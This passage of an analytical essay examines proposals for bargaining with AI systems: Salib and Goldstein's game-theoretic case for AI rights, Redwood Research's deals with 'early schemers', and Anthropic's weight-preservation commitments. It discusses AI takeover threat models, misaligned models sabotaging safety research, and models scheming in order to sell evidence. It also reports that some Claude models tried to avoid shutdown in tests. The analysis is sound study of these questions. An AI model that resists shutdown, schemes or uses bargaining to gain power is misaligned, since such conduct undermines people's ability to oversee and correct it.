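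How sure the AI system must be that humans will not attack before it should trade depends on how much trade is worth. If trade is worth 5,001, the AI system should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure. If trade is worth 10,000, a one in six chance that humans will not attack is enough. A cautious player would therefore trade only if the gains were well above 5,000.

To build confidence, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still command the systems. If people pay for work they could have taken without paying, that is good evidence that they intend to cooperate.

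They also cite research on people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. This is moderately good evidence about human groups, but neither side legally owned the other in any of these cases.

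### Whether the gains from trade last

In the model, a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each side discounts future gains by 5% a year, trading once a month forever is worth only about 700 today. The sides would have to trade more than 80 times a year for this value to exceed 5,000. That seems achievable in a large economy, but an AI system that expected its developer to replace it within months would discount the future much more heavily.

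The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. A real attacker might keep its past earnings, and then only the loss of future trade would deter it. If both sides knew when trade would end, each would have a reason to attack shortly before then. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no known last round.

Trade also requires that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI systems become better than people at every job, people could keep a comparative advantage, meaning that they would give up less than an AI system would by doing certain jobs. In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

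An AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it can use all its computer chips for mathematics. This works if the system is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case.

Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect trade to last longer than many people assume, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI system could maintain its servers with robots that used very few chips, it would offer people very little to do that work.

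### When the AI system becomes much stronger

Salib and Goldstein also explain peace by the cost of war. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

This reasoning can hold for a stronger AI system, but people would get worse terms. If the system had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5% of resources, it could expect to end up with about 90% of the original resources by fighting, so people could keep at most about 10% in a peaceful settlement. An AI system that could win without any losses would have no reason to settle, and Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to it.

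The harder case is a moderately powerful system that uses its new rights to become unbeatable, for example by spending its earnings on research, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on duties, such as keeping records for regulators and not improving itself without human oversight. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the system gain power, because the breach might cause no immediate harm. They would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

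People could also increase what AI systems would lose by attacking. For example, people could build a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than humans.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that where rights make any difference, they probably reduce the danger. This conclusion depends on their claim that conflict is practically certain without rights. If developers could keep control of moderately powerful systems by other means, giving those systems wealth would add a risk without preventing a war. The duties would also be hardest to enforce against a system that was close to becoming unbeatable, which is when they would matter most.

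### Whether people would honour the rights

Courts could enforce an AI system's contracts against people much as they enforce a company's. The greater threat to the system is a legislature that taxes away its earnings or repeals its rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely tax foreign companies, which also cannot vote, so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because they would lose the benefits of trade.

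One of their own historical examples, the Portuguese Inquisition, is less reassuring. It seized the assets of rich merchants, which made foreign merchants reluctant to do business with Portugal. The seizures continued even though they damaged trade.

Salib and Goldstein also assure readers that people could override the rights if an AI system did something terrible. This answers the objection that granting rights too early would be irreversible. But the possibility of an override gives AI systems a reason to doubt that the rights would protect them in a crisis, including one that another AI system caused.

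### What a party needs in order to promise

A promise is worth little unless the party that made it still exists when it falls due, has the means to keep it, and stands to gain or lose by its choice. A company meets all three conditions. Its debts stay with it when its staff change, creditors can seize its assets, and its owners want it to survive.

An AI system has no assets under current law, and even if it had some, the threat of losing them might not change its behaviour. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a deal requires at least that an AI system behaves better when people offer one and responds to whether they keep their word. People can lure ants with honey, but ants fail this test because they will follow the next trail even if someone took the last one away.

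The essay's requirement concerns behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems really want anything. It is a sensible standard for small deals that people can check at once, but an AI system making a promise that must hold for years also needs a lasting identity.

### Copies, updates and retired models

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, retrain it next month and replace it next year. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player and leave open how to count them. They suggest that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate would in effect be one decision-maker. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) raises the practical problem that a deal made in one chat may not bind the model in others.

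At least four things could be the AI party to an agreement. Two of them depend on the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves.

| Who makes the promise | What happens when the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|
| One running copy | The promise has probably lapsed already, when the copy stopped running |
| Every copy with the same weights | Nobody is left to perform, unless the developer runs the old weights again |
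| The developer's whole series of models | The new model inherits a promise it did not make |
| A company or fund set up for the AI system | The fund still owes its debts, but the new model may not care about them |

A court could most easily deal with the fund, because it would have a name, an address and money. But a fund can only pay compensation, and if an AI system had promised to stop sabotaging safety research, people would want every copy to keep that promise.

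Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests some ways to tell a model's other copies about a deal. The developer could put a summary of the deal at the start of every prompt, or train the model on documents about it. With both methods, however, the developer would control the AI's memory of the deal, so an independent body would have to keep the original text.

If a developer retrains a model after making a deal with it, the new version may behave differently even though the old one didn't choose the change. It would be fair for the developer to bear that risk and still pay for whatever the old version had done.

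### Small deals with AI systems that may be misaligned

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, proposes much smaller deals that require no new rights. The deals would be with "early schemers", AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

A misaligned AI system is in a weak position because its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model, which may have different goals and owe it nothing. But people can negotiate with it now. In return for payment, it might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or point out security holes. Its evidence could persuade people not to release a more dangerous successor.

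The payment would be a donation to a foundation that serves the AI system's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

Some services are much easier to check than others. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people can often verify evidence of misalignment immediately, but may need years to tell whether a system did its best on safety research. A promise not to seize power is even harder to verify. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, with payments that people cannot take back.

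In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers from Redwood Research and Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks, together with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections to the person at Anthropic responsible for model welfare. The experiment is better evidence that giving models a way to object helps than that they respond to payment.

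Payment could also encourage scheming. Transformer suggests that if a developer paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme and keep the evidence to sell. Salib told the magazine that confessing could be a bad deal for the AI system too, since its developer might respond by modifying it or refusing to release it.

If A's ministry offered its AI agent a reward for explaining why the agent accepted 3%, the ministry should give the reward only for information it could confirm independently, such as the location of a hidden instruction in one of B's messages.

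### Making human promises credible

An AI system has good reasons to distrust an offer from humans. It cannot sue to enforce an agreement, and humans could easily empty a bank account in its name. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, developers can also implant plausible false beliefs in a model by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. Developers routinely test models in made-up situations, so a real offer may look like another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* considers when developers should refrain from lying to their models for this reason.

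Transformer reports that some researchers propose a formal honesty policy for AI developers. Developers would attach a tag to messages that are true, including genuine offers, and would compensate models they had deceived in safety tests. The drawback is that many tests depend on deception. A developer could also misuse the tag once and then train the model to trust it anyway, so outsiders would have to check how the developer uses the tag.

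*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also suggests that the developer give the AI system computing power to try implanting false beliefs in a copy of itself, so that it could learn how hard models like it are to fool. The experiments would not be conclusive, because the developer could fake their results too.

The proposals differ in whom the AI system has to trust. It would rely on courts under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, and mainly on the foundation's trustees under Redwood Research's. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) relies less on courts accepting novel claims and more on particular people keeping their word. One could ask the AI system which arrangement it finds most convincing.

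The people making the offer may also lack the authority to make it. An AI company can promise its own money but not a share of humanity's future resources, and it cannot bind a government not to confiscate what it pays. The AI system would have the same problem as State B in the tariff case, which had to find out whether anyone with authority had approved a message.

### What developers have promised their models

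In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes this commitment, the main public one Anthropic has made about its models. The company also promised to interview models before retiring them.

Anthropic conducted a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement. The model's answers were broadly neutral, but included requests to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published a support page.

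Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full deprecation process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception and kept the model available after retirement, partly because it was popular. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company has not promised to do the same for future models or to act on models' preferences in every case. Keeping every model available would be expensive, since the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

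One motive was safety, because some Claude models had, in tests, tried to avoid being shut down. A model with less to lose from retirement has less reason to resist it, which is close to Salib and Goldstein's reasoning.

These commitments are not agreements, because the company wrote them alone and can change them, and no model can enforce them. Preserving the weights is still useful because it keeps open the possibility of compensating a model later for something it did. The interviews give a model a chance to state its preferences, but the company asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

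### Who could represent an AI system

An AI system that bargains for itself might still need a person to sign documents, hold money and go to court. A developer's staff know the model best, but they work for the company it is bargaining with. Anthropic's welfare lead, for example, could pass on a model's objections but could hardly sue Anthropic for breaking a promise.

The foundation that Redwood Research proposes would be more independent. Its trustees would have a legal duty to serve the AI systems it made deals with, but could not do anything illegal or dangerous to humanity. Existing law does not provide for such a duty, so the foundation would also have to choose trustees who cared about the task. Redwood Research suggests looking for a country whose law would let someone take action against trustees who betrayed their mission. That person or body should not be the developer.

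The trustees would also have to know what the AI system wanted. They could ask it, but different copies might give different answers, and training shapes all of the answers. When a journalist from Transformer asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, it replied that "even the AI you asked can't certify its own wants". A human guardian would have the same difficulty. The trustees could ask many copies in different ways and give weight only to preferences that stayed the same.

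This may be good enough for small deals. If a model consistently chose one charity, the trustees could give the money to that charity without settling whether the model really cared. They would need much better evidence before agreeing to anything hard to reverse, such as letting the developer retrain the model they represented.
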